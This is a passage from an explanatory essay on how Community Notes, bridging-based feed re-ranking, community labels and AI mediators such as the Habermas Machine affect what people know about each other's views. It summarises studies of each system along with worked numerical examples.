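In Chuai and colleagues' data, 30.2 per cent of the notes that X displayed later lost that status. Notes on health and politics were more likely to disappear, as were notes on posts by verified users and people with many followers. Notes on science and the economy were more likely to stay.

Displaying a note draws in new raters. The number of ratings rose by 17 per cent for notes that stayed up and by 90 per cent for notes that later disappeared. Most of the new ratings were favourable, but people whose rating history was opposed to the writer's became more negative, especially about notes that later disappeared. These opponents gave only 7.9 per cent of the ratings in the four hours before and after display.

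The earlier example shows how so few people can matter. Say that X displays Note B, and twelve more right-leaning raters then arrive and all reject it. Approval on the right falls from 8 out of 10 to 8 out of 22, or 36 per cent. The note intercept becomes the average of 0.80 and 0.36, minus 0.2, which is 0.38. Note B disappears, even though 80 of its 112 raters approve of it. (The real algorithm would also re-estimate everyone's factors, which could soften the effect.)

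Chuai and colleagues conclude that notes disappear more because of polarised rating than because of poor quality. When they reran the algorithm without the opponents' ratings, the notes that had disappeared gained the most in score. This result supports their conclusion less than it seems to, because removing a note's harshest critics would raise its score even if the critics were right. The data can't show whether the low ratings came from honest disagreement, partisan reflex or an organised campaign.

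There is some direct evidence of organised campaigns against notes. The Tow Center, a journalism research centre, reported in the Columbia Journalism Review on a Telegram channel called Shadow of Ezra, which had over 160,000 subscribers. A note on one of the channel's X posts gained "helpful" status after about three hours. The channel asked subscribers to rate the note unhelpful, and it lost that status about a day later. The Tow Center found at least twenty similar appeals by this channel and another. Since nearly a third of displayed notes disappear anyway, one case doesn't prove that the appeal worked.

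Bridging protects X better against people who want to force a note into view than against people who want to remove one. A campaign from one side can't easily push up a note, because the algorithm attributes those raters' approval to their viewpoint, but it can remove a note that needed that side's support. To limit manipulation, X ignores people who have rated fewer than ten notes, filters out those whose ratings consistently differ from the consensus, and usually fixes a note's status after two weeks. A patient group could still build up ordinary-looking accounts beforehand.

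Readers can also infer less about one another when notes disappear. Someone who saw a note on Monday can't be sure that a friend who opens the same post on Tuesday will see it.

### Notes written by AI

Since September 2025, X has let outside developers run AI systems that propose notes. These systems choose from posts that users have flagged, and their notes need the same human ratings as any others. The rating screen marks these notes as AI-generated. The Columbia Journalism Review reported that, at an early stage, the Tow Center counted eight AI accounts that wrote 5 to 10 per cent of the notes visible each day.

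Li and Bakker ran one of these writers from November 2025 to January 2026. It published 1,614 notes, which they compared with 1,332 human notes on the same posts, using 108,169 ratings. On the scale from 0 to 1, neutral and left-leaning raters scored the AI notes about 0.10 higher than the human ones. Among right-leaning raters the advantage was only about 0.01, and in Li and Bakker's fitted model it turns negative for raters with factors above roughly 0.55. The AI notes therefore did less well with right-leaning raters, one of the groups whose agreement bridging is meant to secure. Raters described the AI notes as more neutral and better sourced.

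X nevertheless displayed a smaller share of the AI notes, 13 per cent against 18 per cent of the human ones. Two-thirds of the human notes on posts with both kinds were submitted first, and the human notes collected more ratings (a median of 51, against 22). When Li and Bakker recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes scored slightly higher, 0.21 against 0.18.

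*AI Writers on Community Notes*, from the think tank R Street Institute, reports display rates of 18.0 per cent for AI notes and 8.9 per cent for human notes from September 2025 to March 2026. These findings differ from Li and Bakker's, but the two studies are compatible. R Street compared AI notes with all human notes, including those on posts that hardly anyone had flagged, while Li and Bakker compared notes on the same posts, which is the fairer test of the writing.

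AI has not yet made verdicts much faster. R Street found a median of about six hours from proposal to verdict for both kinds of note. In the example with Rosa and Tom, six hours is too long even if someone proposes the note the moment the post appears.

In February 2026 X added collaborative notes, which an AI system drafts and then revises in response to contributors' suggestions. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026) covers all 19,146 versions up to May. The suggestions made the notes more helpful on average, but only 1.8 per cent of collaborative notes reached helpful status, compared with 14.1 per cent of other AI notes and 9.0 per cent of human notes.

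A shortage of raters explains part of this. The median collaborative note had five raters, the minimum for a score, and only 41 per cent of those who rated a first version also rated the second. A revision that might have won over critics of the first version therefore often goes to other people instead. But 76 per cent of the posts with collaborative notes had no other kind of note, so even a low success rate adds some coverage.

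X also runs a writer of its own, the Community Writer, which Miller and colleagues evaluated over four weeks in June 2026. It works in stages:

1. A model trained on past results predicts which flagged posts could get a helpful note and drops most of the rest.
2. Two language models research each remaining post and draft notes.
3. Other models reject drafts that raters seem unlikely to approve.
4. After a note has gone up for rating, the system deletes it if the first few ratings are discouraging.

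The Community Writer proposed 41 per cent of all notes and supplied 52 per cent of those that X displayed, while using 22 per cent of the ratings. The daily number of displayed notes, from AI and human writers together, rose by 86 per cent in the year after X admitted AI writers. Among posts with a displayed note, 42 per cent had notes only from AI and 30 per cent only from people.

X reported these figures about its own product, though others can check them against its public data. They show that the writer is good at winning approval, which X trained it to do. A note may win approval without being accurate, for instance if a calm tone makes a weak correction more acceptable. Selecting posts by their chance of success could also leave even more posts on contested subjects without notes, because the system may drop a divisive post before writing a note.

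Another worry is that a few writers now supply much of the text. Indicator, a publication that covers online deception, reported in 2026 that eight AI bots were writing half of the notes. It described power passing to "a tiny group of hobbyists and researchers", but in October *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* (DiResta, 2026) reported that X itself runs the six AI writers that dominate the programme. Arjmandi-Lari and colleagues found that human writing was concentrated too, with 1 per cent of authors having written 36 per cent of the helpful notes since 2024. But those authors were many separate people, while X is one company with an interest in which posts get corrected.

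Human raters still decide which notes appear, so a displayed AI note is as good evidence of agreement across divides as a displayed human one. But raters can only choose among the notes they get. If neither the Community Writer nor a person writes a note on a subject, readers will see no note and won't be able to tell why.

### Meta's programme

Meta announced in January 2025 that it would stop paying professional fact-checkers in the United States, and introduced its own version of Community Notes on Facebook, Instagram and Threads. This version also requires agreement between people who usually disagree. Meta's request for advice, the Oversight Board's *Community Notes PAO Request* (2025), says that the number of ratings needed varies with who is rating. Every note must include one link, which Meta displays with the note.

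In September 2026 Meta said that Community Notes was now bigger than fact-checking. Mantzarlis (2026) replied in *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking* that notes had covered just 3 per cent of the false Instagram posts that one fact-checking website had debunked. Both claims could be true, because a large programme can still miss most of the posts that professionals consider false. The website's selection was not a random sample of false posts, so the 3 per cent doesn't measure coverage across Instagram, but it suggests that notes and professional checks seldom cover the same posts.

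The 2026 midterms were the first nationwide US vote since the change. In *Meta's election Community Notes caught politicians — but weren't always fact checks*, Mantzarlis (2026) found notes on politicians' posts, but some of the notes did not check a fact. When such a note is displayed, readers may learn that people from both sides welcomed the comment, but not whether the post was true.

As of November 2025, Meta did not allow notes on private posts, messages or events. People often make plans together in these places, where it would help them most to know that everyone had seen the same correction.

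## Re-ranked personal feeds and labels that say who agrees

Community Notes adds text beneath a post without moving it. Bridging can also determine which posts a person sees. A language model estimates how each party would receive the posts in someone's feed and moves the more widely acceptable ones up. Experiments suggest that this re-ranking makes people slightly less hostile to the other party. But a re-ranked feed looks like any other, so its reader learns nothing about what other people are seeing. A 2025 proposal would supply some of that information through labels naming the communities where a post is accepted or disputed.

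### How a language model re-orders a feed

Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, tested five rankers, three of which won a competition among researchers. The one closest to Community Notes, called Diverse Approval, worked through a browser extension:

1. When the user opened Facebook, Reddit or X, the extension intercepted the first few dozen posts and passed them to the researchers' server.
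2. A small language model picked out the "civic" posts, meaning those about political or social issues.
3. The server replaced these with civic posts from a pool that it had gathered from news outlets, politicians and other sources. A larger model, GPT-4o-mini, had scored each post in the pool from 1 to 5 for how valuable, interesting and engaging an average Democrat would find it, and again for an average Republican.
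4. Only posts with at least 3 from both parties were eligible, and the server favoured those whose lower score was highest.
5. If less than 15 per cent of the batch was civic, the server added more such posts.

A post that scores 3 with both Democrats and Republicans is therefore eligible, while one that scores 5 with Democrats and 2 with Republicans is not, even though its average is higher. The scores are a model's predictions, so a post can be eligible without any actual Democrat or Republican having approved of it, unlike a displayed Community Note. Stray and colleagues did not systematically check the predictions against people's judgements.

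The extension put the new posts into the feed without marking them. Suppose such a ranker shows 90 per cent of Rosa's town a report that her project with Tom is good. Rosa sees the report but knows that feeds are personal, so she might think there is only a 0.3 chance that Tom has seen it. Joining is then worth at most 3 to her, and she stays out. If she and Tom both knew that 90 per cent of the town had been shown the report, joining could be worth up to 9.

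### Six months on three platforms

The experiment ran from September 2024 to February 2025. Stray and colleagues randomly assigned 9,386 users to one of the five rankers or to a control group that kept the platforms' own ranking. They surveyed users at the start, just before the US presidential election and just before the inauguration, though only 3,739 answered the last survey.

Their main outcome was affective polarisation, which is dislike of the other party relative to one's own. They measured it by asking people how warmly they felt towards each party and how comfortable they were having friends in it. The table gives effects in standard deviations, with those significant at the 5 per cent level in bold.

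| Ranker | What it did | Affective polarisation | Quality of experience | Perceived support for violence in the other party |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moved up posts and comments showing compassion, curiosity or reasoning | −0.015 | −0.025 | +0.011 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Did the same and moved down insults, threats and outrage | **−0.042** | −0.016 | −0.017 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced the most political fifth of posts, preferring ones that defied party stereotypes | −0.020 | **−0.064** | +0.072 |
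| Diverse Approval | Replaced civic posts with ones predicted to appeal to both parties | −0.011 | −0.010 | −0.004 |
| Add News | Added posts from 95 reliable outlets of varied politics | **−0.044** | **−0.068** | +0.024 |
| All five together | | **−0.027** | **−0.038** | +0.018 |

The effect on polarisation is small. People rated their own party about 40 degrees warmer than the other on a 100-degree scale, and the rankers narrowed that gap by about 1.5 degrees. Roughly half of the overall change came from people rating their own party less warmly. The result would not remain statistically significant after a strict correction for testing ten main outcomes, but all five estimates are in the same direction, which makes chance a less likely explanation.

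Time on Facebook fell by 0.37 minutes a day and time on Reddit by 0.20, while time on X rose by 0.32. Diverse Approval was an exception, cutting time on X by half a minute. These changes are roughly a tenth of average daily use, which was only about five and a half minutes on Facebook, three on X and two on Reddit. The extension didn't work on phones, where people do most of their scrolling, so the rankers had little opportunity to change anyone's mind.

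Users reported slightly worse experiences overall, mainly because of Add News and Challenging Stereotypes, which both added posts from accounts that users had not chosen to follow. Users' general trust in other people rose by 1.7 points on a 100-point scale. The researchers found no effect on well-being, empathy with the other party, support for partisan violence or knowledge of the news. Even Add News did not improve users' knowledge of the news.

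### Beliefs about the other party

The most important null result for coordination concerns a second-order belief. Users guessed how much an average member of the other party would say violence was justified in pursuing that party's goals, and whether that person would ever accept sending threatening messages to rival leaders. Across all five rankers, the estimated change was +0.018 standard deviations, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly −0.035 to +0.07. If the rankers made these guesses less alarming at all, the average improvement was probably tiny.

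The Challenging Stereotypes ranker did no better, although its designers hoped it would correct what people think the other party believes. Its estimated effect was +0.072, in the direction of seeing the other party as *more* violent. This estimate falls just short of statistical significance, and with five rankers, one such result could easily be chance.

Mernyk and colleagues had reduced support for violence by telling people how the other party really answered questions about it. A feed instead shows examples, such as a prominent conservative backing a Democrat. Readers may see such a post as an exception, and they would be partly right, since the ranker picked posts for being surprising. To learn what is typical of a party, people need a statistic or a representative sample. Most posts also didn't have to mention violence, so it may be unreasonable to expect them to change beliefs about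 it.

The surveys did not measure what Democrats thought Republicans believed about Democrats, or whether Democrats thought Republicans were seeing the same posts.

The design also limits what we can conclude from the null result. Treated users were scattered among untreated ones, so nearly all of a treated user's friends kept their ordinary feeds. The experiment can therefore estimate the effect of changing one person's feed, but not the effect of changing everyone's. Stray and colleagues expect a platform-wide change to do more, because less hostile users would share less hostile posts and politicians would adapt what they write. This is plausible, but the experiment provides no evidence for it. The experiment also could not have produced common knowledge, because even a treated user who guessed what the ranker was doing would have been right to think that her friends were seeing something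 else.

### A shorter experiment on X

In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) tested a similar extension on 1,256 users of X in the summer before the 2024 US election. A language model checked each political post for eight features, including partisan animosity, support for undemocratic practices and opposition to bipartisanship. Posts with at least four of these features counted as hostile and made up about a tenth of people's feeds.

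After three days without changes, the researchers altered some participants' feeds for a week. One experiment pushed hostile posts far down the feed, which cut exposure to them by 91 per cent. Participants ended up 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party than the control group (95 per cent confidence interval 0.2 to 4.1). A parallel experiment added hostile posts, raising exposure by 23 per cent, and its participants ended up 2.5 degrees colder. People also felt less angry and sad while reading the feed with fewer hostile posts, but this difference had disappeared by the final survey. Neither experiment clearly changed how much people used X.

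Stray and colleagues describe the two sets of results as similar, but their 1.5 degrees is a change in the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other, and part of it came from people feeling less warm towards their own. The effect on warmth towards the other party was therefore smaller than in the earlier experiment. Piccardi's participants also had much more exposure, averaging 44 minutes a day with X open in front of them.

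Three-quarters of those participants said they had noticed no effect on their experience, and others guessed at changes the researchers had not made. Chenyan Jia, one of the researchers, told Northeastern University that "you can't notice anything" about the re-ranking. This makes the results more credible, because people who don't know what an experiment is changing can't adjust their answers to suit it. They also can't use the change to work out what anyone else has seen.

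### Labels that name a community

*Community by Design*, by Glen Weyl, Luke Thorburn, Audrey Tang and colleagues, starts from common knowledge rather than hostility. It treats communities as groups organised around common beliefs, which are more than the average of members' private beliefs. A sceptical subgroup can weaken a common belief because everyone else must take the subgroup's doubts into account.

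Weyl and colleagues want feeds to favour two kinds of post. Bridging posts are accepted across a community's main internal divisions. Balancing posts represent one side of a division, and readers can move from them to the other sides. The distinction comes from the Hutchins Commission, which in 1947 asked the US press to present shared facts and values as well as a fair picture of society's different groups. The system would work as follows:

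1. The platform infers which communities exist and who belongs to them.
2. For each post and community, it estimates how interested members are, how widely they accept the post, and how strongly the post belongs to one side of a dispute. It multiplies interest by the larger of the other two numbers.
3. It adds up a reader's scores across her communities, giving more weight to those she is more devoted to. Posts with higher totals become more prominent.
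4. It attaches a label such as "Americans agree on" or "Americans are debating", perhaps with a handshake or a pair of fists.
5. A reader who clicks on "debating" gets a summary of each side's arguments, which a language model could write.

Suppose Rosa gives her town a weight of 0.7 and her trade union 0.3. We leave out the formula's term for Rosa herself.

| Post | Score in the town | Score in the union | Weighted total |
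|---|---|---|---|
| New bus timetable | 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40 (accepted) | 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10 (accepted) | 0.31 |
| Call for a strike | 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24 (disputed) | 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 (accepted) | 0.41 |

The strike call ranks higher, and Rosa can see from its labels that her union agrees with it and her town is debating it. An ordinary feed might show her the same post without those labels. Communities could also pay to increase their weight, so money would influence a post's prominence but not whether its label shows that members accept it.

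A platform could infer communities from people's follows, stated memberships, likes, reading habits and the language of their posts. It would then look for someone to represent each community and ask members whether they wanted to belong. *Finding Common Ground* (2026) offers some support for treating memberships as evidence of what people share. It used Bluesky's starter packs, which are user-made lists of accounts, as signs of community membership. The more communities two people shared, the more common ground they had, especially if the communities covered different topics. This held regardless of how close the two were in the follow network.

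Weyl and colleagues admit that higher-order beliefs are hard to describe and even harder to get people to report, so these data have to stand in for them. The data can mislead in cases of pluralistic ignorance. If the 80 employees who want to abolish the weekly meeting all privately "like" a post against it, the platform's data will show wide agreement, even though each employee still thinks that only about 30 colleagues share the view. A label reading "your colleagues agree" would be wrong if it meant that they already had a common belief, but it could help them form one.

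### What a reader could infer from a label

Weyl and colleagues want readers to conclude that other members are seeing the same post with the same label. This would go beyond Community Notes, whose readers have to guess whether the raters were typical of other people. But the platform can't label a post until enough members have reacted to it, and those members will have seen it without the label. Suppose 80 per cent of Rosa's union eventually see a post calling for a strike, half of them before the label appears. When Rosa sees the label, she can put the chance that a given fellow member also sees it at only 0.4. If the platform also showed the label to the earlier viewers, that chance could rise to 0.8.

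A label can also accurately report that a community agrees on something false. Thorburn, quoted in Iyer's *Can Social Media Bring Us Together?* (2025), replied that a false post would have to compete with posts that bridge the reader's other communities, and that the labels would show where it was contested. This helps only if at least one of those communities disputes the post. Otherwise, the label will make it easier for people to coordinate around the false belief. Weyl and colleagues acknowledge a related danger, citing evidence that the Nazi party consolidated power fastest in parts of Weimar Germany with strong social ties.

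Iyer reported that some platforms were interested but nobody had tried the system. No test of the labels seems to have appeared since. Weyl and colleagues suggest that platforms test them by checking whether people become more accurate about what other groups believe. That would measure second-order beliefs, but not whether readers expect others to have seen the label.

### What visible approval shows

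Platforms already display a cruder sign of agreement, the number of likes and shares on a post. Epstein, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *How many others have shared this?*, found that people were more likely to like and share a post when they could see that many others had. Showing the counts, rather than hiding them, also increased the sharing of true news relative to false news.

Readers also draw conclusions about who tends to comment. In an experiment with posts about racial justice, *The Influence of the Vocal Few* (2026) found that supportive comments led people to name progressives as the group more likely to comment, while opposing comments had the reverse effect. People based these judgments on comments the researchers had selected.

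Such impressions can mislead even when every account is genuine. Suppose only five people in a town of 100 post about a topic, but every other resident follows all five, along with 20 people who never mention it. A fifth of the accounts in each of those residents' feeds then discuss the topic, although only a twentieth of the town does. *Strong Friendship Paradox in Social Networks* (2024) describes real cases in which this kind of bias made topics look up to four times as popular as they were. A label based on the whole community could correct the mistake. According to research cited in *RTs != Endorsements* (2024), people judge their immediate circle fairly well but wider populations much less accurately.

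Approval can also be faked. *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments* (2016) notes that people often take the scores on Reddit comments as the prevailing opinion, although a top comment may be false or unpopular with the wider public, perhaps because of manipulation. Manipulators would target community labels too. Weyl and colleagues do not assume that a platform can tell real people or communities from fake ones, and they suggest asking for proof of personhood or membership. Faking an "agree" label would be harder than inflating a like count, because the fake accounts would also have to pass as members of the community's opposing subgroups.

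One response to misleading counts is to hide them. *Improving social media for democratic discourse* (2026) proposes a feed without visible counts, in which reactions go privately to the post's creator and the ranking algorithm. Instagram tried hiding like totals for two years and now lets users choose whether to hide them. Such a feed would spare readers a distorted picture of what others think, but it would also remove one of the few ways they learn about each other.

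X took a smaller step by hiding who had liked a post. *Hiding Liker Identity Did Not Increase Engagement With Reputationally Risky Content* (2026) reports that people said they were more willing to like controversial posts when nobody could see them, but engagement with such posts did not rise. If people do hold back in public, private likes are the better guide to what they think. But a public like also shows that someone is willing to be seen agreeing. That willingness matters more to Rosa when she is deciding whether to strike, because colleagues who support the strike only in private may not walk out with her.

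## AI-written group statements

Some AI systems write a new text for a whole group to endorse, instead of choosing among texts that individuals have written, as ranking systems do. The best-tested of these is Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine, which uses caucus mediation. It collects each member's opinion in private and drafts statements that it predicts the group will accept. Members learn which wording won, but little about who accepts it or how firmly.

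### How the Habermas Machine works

Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested the machine mostly on groups of five. The groups discussed questions such as whether the UK should lower the voting age to 16. Each question took about 15 minutes:

1. Each member privately writes an opinion of 10 to 200 words.
2. The machine drafts four candidate statements from these opinions.
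3. The members rate and rank the candidates, and an election based on their rankings picks a winner.
4. Each member privately writes a critique of the winner.
5. The machine drafts four revised statements, using the opinions, the critiques and the first winner. The members rank these too, which gives a second winner.
6. Each member says which of the two winners they prefer.

The machine also runs simulated elections before the members see any candidates. A large language model writes 16 possible statements, and a smaller one predicts how each member would rank them, given what that member wrote. The machine combines the predicted rankings and keeps only the winning statement. It repeats this process to produce each of the four candidates.

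The smaller model was trained on the rankings of earlier participants. It gives every statement a score for each person, and the gap between two scores determines how likely the person is to prefer one statement to the other. If one statement scores a point higher than another, the probability that the person prefers it is about 73 per cent.

### Combining the rankings

The simulated and real elections both use the Schulze method, which compares statements in pairs. Suppose Ann, Ben and Cal are discussing whether to close their high street to cars. Statement A is to close it, statement B is to keep it open, and statement C is to close it on Saturdays as a trial.

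| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ann** | A | C | B |
| **Ben** | B | C | A |
| **Cal** | C | A | B |

Each statement is one person's first choice, so counting first choices would produce a tie. But Ben and Cal prefer C to A, and Ann and Cal prefer C to B. C wins because it beats each of the others two to one.

Majority preferences can also form a cycle. In a group of nine, seven people might prefer A to B, six B to C, and five C to A. The Schulze method also counts indirect wins, each of which is as strong as its weakest step. A beats C indirectly, through B, with strength six, while C's direct win over A has strength five. A also beats B directly with strength seven, while B's indirect win over A, through C, has strength five, so A is the overall winner. The method also prevents near-copies of a statement from splitting its vote, which matters when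 one model writes all 16 candidates.

A statement can win without everyone accepting it. If Ann and Cal had put C first and Ben had put it last, C would still have won. It could even win if all three disliked every candidate, because a ranking shows only which statements a person prefers to others. When the machine returns C, none of them can tell from the text how much support it has.

### The 2024 experiments

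Tessler and colleagues studied 5,734 people in the UK. To compare the machine with human mediators, they recruited 75 groups of six and randomly chose one member of each to write a rival statement. These mediators received training and earned a bonus whenever the group preferred their text. The groups preferred the machine's statement 56 per cent of the time. Its statements were longer, averaging 126 words to the mediators' 105, but members still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers controlled for length.

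The human mediators were not professionals, so the result shows only that the machine can outperform motivated amateurs. Outside raters found its statements clearer and more informative than the mediators', but saw no clear difference in how fairly they summarised the opinions or whether they included the minority's view.

In three further experiments, members preferred the revised winner to the first one 64 to 68 per cent of the time. To check whether they favoured it merely because they had worked on it, the researchers ran another test in which everyone wrote critiques but the machine used them for only some of the statements. Members ranked those statements higher than the others.

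The groups also became less divided. Tessler and colleagues measured agreement as the gap between the percentages of members for and against a position. If four of five members are in favour and one is against, agreement is 60 points. Across the three experiments, which had 1,692 participants, agreement rose by about 8 points on average. In the first experiment, the share of unanimous groups rose from 23 to 39 per cent.

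Another 372 people read and rated each other's opinions instead of group statements. They saw more directly what the others thought, but their agreement did not change. The comparison is imperfect because these groups also skipped the critiques. The AI may not have been essential, since an exploratory analysis found similar convergence in rounds where the human mediator's statement beat the machine's.

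*Beyond Polarization* (2026) points out that opinions can converge because people conform or because arguments persuade them. The agreement score cannot distinguish between the two. Members said their views had moved towards the group's in 30 per cent of rounds and had not changed in 60 per cent.

To see how the machine's statements represented minorities, the researchers used a language model to place each text on a scale between the two sides of a question. The minority averaged 29 per cent of the group, and its opinions had the same weight in the first statements. After the critiques, that weight rose to 36 per cent. Members' own views still moved more often towards the majority, which grew in 29 to 32 per cent of rounds, while the minority grew in 20 to 26 per cent.

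The researchers then held an online citizens' assembly with 200 people who were demographically representative of the UK. Over three weekly sessions in 2023, every group discussed the same nine questions, and agreement rose as it had before. Views also moved in the same direction in many groups. Support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60 to 75 per cent and support for making asylum easier from 39 to 51 per cent, but views on Brexit did not change.

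If the machine's statements had leaned one way, they could have pushed people in that direction. Tessler and colleagues found no statistically significant link between the statements' slant and changes in opinion, but the estimate was positive and imprecise, so they can't rule out a modest influence.

### What each participant knows

In the published procedure, members never see each other's opinions, critiques, rankings or ratings. The table shows what they can work out instead.

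| Step | What a member sees | What it suggests about the others |
|---|---|---|
| Writing an opinion | The question | Nothing |
| Ranking the first candidates | Four texts based on everyone's opinions | Which views the group may contain, but not how many people hold them |
| Critiquing the winner | The winning text | This text did best in the group's rankings, by an unknown margin |
| Ranking the revised candidates | Four new texts | Somebody may have objected to the parts that changed |
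| Making the final choice | The two winning texts | The second text also won its election, but the others' final choices remain hidden |

Even the text of a group statement can mislead members about each other. The explainer *Habermas Machine* describes a session on whether voting should be compulsory, in which the winning first statement proposed that the government invest in other ways of raising turnout. None of the participants had suggested this, so a member who took it for somebody else's idea would have been wrong.

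If members know that the whole group receives the winning text, its wording and the fact that it won can become common knowledge, but the members' support for it does not. Suppose the text recommends a project that needs all five members, with the same payoffs as in the joining game. Rosa thinks that each of the other four has an independent 0.85 probability of supporting it. She puts the chance that all four do at 0.52, below the 0.6 she needs, so she stays out. If the machine told everyone together that all five had endorsed the project, she would have much less reason to stay out.

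The main results of the 2024 study include no measure of second-order beliefs. Participants rated their own positions and the statements but did not estimate how many others agreed. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from the same team, says that participants often reported in surveys after the sessions that they had learned about other viewpoints. People can learn that a view exists and still misjudge how common it is. A comment on the explainer proposed measuring how well people predict the opinions of those they disagree with, but nobody seems to have done this for the Habermas Machine.

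### What privacy gains and loses

Caucus mediation gives people less reason to hide what they think, because nobody else in the group hears their opinion and the mediator need not say whose it was. In the weekly meeting example, the 80 employees who want to abolish the meeting might tell a machine so, even after keeping quiet in front of their colleagues.

*Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (2026) uses simulated groups of AI agents to illustrate the danger of open discussion. In each group, 80 per cent of the agents privately opposed a policy, but many went along with it in the discussion. The researchers then asked the dissenting agents what share of the group was privately opposed. Their average estimates were 66, 49 and 42 per cent, depending on the model. The experiment had no human participants, but the employees in the meeting example also underestimate the private opposition.

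A caucus mediator can learn how many employees share a view without telling the group. If it writes "We should end the weekly meeting", each employee learns that this statement won but may wrongly think it won narrowly. "Eighty of us want to end the weekly meeting" would correct that mistake without naming anyone. How much employees learn about each other's views therefore depends partly on what the mediator chooses to include in the statement.

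Participants also miss the chance to build trust. Tessler, Evans and colleagues acknowledge that people may support a policy in principle but fail to carry it out if they don't trust one another. They consider it an open question whether large groups need personal contact for an agreement to last.

### Recording disagreement and merging groups

Tessler, Evans and colleagues describe their aim as common ground rather than shared belief, so a statement could include both a point on which the group agrees and one on which it disagrees. This would help set the agenda for a vote or negotiation. In the high street example, the statement might read, "We agree to try closing the street on Saturdays, but we disagree about closing it for good." Ann would then know that she could count on the trial but not on permanent closure.

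The paper also suggests a way to include many more people. A thousand residents could sit at 100 virtual tables of ten, and the machine would write a statement for each table. It would merge these statements ten at a time, then merge the ten results into one. A summary of ten opinions is much easier to check than a summary of a thousand, and residents could inspect the statements at every level. The researchers have not yet tested this.

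Merging the tables' statements could hide a minority that is spread evenly. Suppose three of the ten people at every table oppose a plan, and each table's statement gives only the majority's view. The views of all 300 opponents would be left out at the first stage, and the final text would look unanimous. If the opponents had all sat together, 30 of the 100 statements would have been against the plan. Statements that recorded how many people disagreed would avoid this. The residents would also need to vote on the final text, since otherwise each would know only what their own table had accepted.

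### Objections and replies

In *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, Palomo Hernández (2025) objects that members write and vote alone, so they never have to defend their views to one another. He also argues that the machine treats agreement as necessary, because the process cannot end with the finding that people's positions are irreconcilable.

A statement of disagreement would partly answer the second objection. The 2024 paper also replies that people may endorse a text as a fair record of "settled disagreement" rather than because they believe all of it. But this makes endorsements harder to interpret. Ann can expect Ben to help with the Saturday trial if he endorses the text because he wants the trial, but not if he only thinks the text describes the group fairly.

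In CACM's *Computation and Deliberation*, Henrik Skaug Sætra points out that the study did not measure whether members came to respect or understand each other, so the machine might produce only "the illusion of consensus". The measured changes in opinion are evidence that more than the wording changed, but they don't show how members' attitudes to one another changed.

Jürgen Habermas, the philosopher the machine is named after, also rejected the association. According to the blog post *Habermas distances himself from Google's “Habermas Machine”* (2025), he told a German newspaper that the researchers had misunderstood his theory. Google DeepMind replied that it did not intend to use his name for any future project.

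Another worry is that a text acceptable to everyone may have little content. Tessler, Evans and colleagues found the statements informative in small groups but warn that they could become short and bland in large ones. Ann and Ben could both endorse "We should make the high street better for everyone", each with a different plan in mind. Even if it were common knowledge that both had endorsed it, neither would know what the other was going to do.

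The machine can also predict people's preferences incorrectly. Suppose it wrongly predicts that Cal would rank the high street statements A, C, B. Ann and Cal would then both appear to prefer A to C, so A would win the simulated election. If the members never saw C, their real votes could not correct this error. Such errors may be more common for people who write in non-standard English, because language models can be worse at predicting their preferences.

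Tessler, Evans and colleagues suggest showing people the predictions about them so that they can correct mistakes. The system could also ask questions when a prediction is uncertain. A larger model does not automatically predict better. Without training for the task, Gemini 1.5 Pro, a much larger model, predicted rankings less well than the machine's small model. More recent models may do better.

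*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) concludes more broadly from such criticisms that people's endorsement alone does not show that the process was good, because they must also be able to trace how a system has represented their contributions, and to contest and change the result. These abilities would also help members judge whether other members' endorsements rest on an accurate account of what those members think.

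People may also trust the machine too much or too little. In a letter to *Science*, the political theorists Joshua Cohen and Henrik Kugelberg argued that participants may have trusted it because they misunderstood its design, according to the research group MINT's summary, *Letter in Science (2025)*. By contrast, *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) cites a study of 1,850 people in Germany who were less willing to join a deliberation if AI helped to run it, especially if they were already sceptical of AI. They had not seen any AI-written statements, so experience might change their minds. But even someone who trusts the machine may hesitate to act on its statement if she thinks the others don't trust it.

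### Since 2024

Nobody seems to have published an independent replication of the experiments with human groups, or a study of the machine in a real political decision. Participants in the 2024 experiments had little reason to misstate their opinions because nothing depended on the result. Tessler, Evans and colleagues recognise that people in a real dispute might do so strategically. If Ben pretended to reject every plan except his own, the machine might draft a statement closer to what he wanted.

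Simulated groups are a poor substitute for further human experiments, because they can show too little convergence as well as too much. *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (2026) also includes a small study in which 20 people discussed the ethics of using AI in hiring. Participants who had experience of job hunting began with different opinions from those who had none, but discussion closed most of the gap. When AI agents replayed the discussions, two versions of the simulation narrowed the gap by only about 35 per cent as much as the human discussions had.

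Some researchers want AI to help people find agreement themselves. *Agora* (2026) presents a system that teaches people to do this by letting them practise with AI characters based on real people's views. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) distinguishes systems that discover a consensus among positions people have already stated from systems that generate one. It argues for discovery, because generating a consensus could replace people's own deliberation. It also recommends showing people how opinions are distributed, which can correct false beliefs about what others think without the AI taking a side.

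Whether an AI mediator selects a member's statement or writes its own matters for coordination. If it finds a sentence that one member wrote and reports that four of the five members support it, the others learn that member's view and how popular it is. If it writes a compromise itself, the group may get a more acceptable plan, but someone still has to find out who supports it.

### Several statements for one group

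Generative social choice, which Sara Fish and colleagues proposed in 2023, returns a set of statements rather than one. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) outlines the method. For 100 people and five statements, each statement should represent 20 people:

1. A language model writes a statement intended to win strong support from 20 people.
2. A language model predicts how each person would rate it.
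3. The 20 people with the highest predicted ratings count as represented, and the method sets them aside.
4. The process repeats with everyone else until there are five statements.

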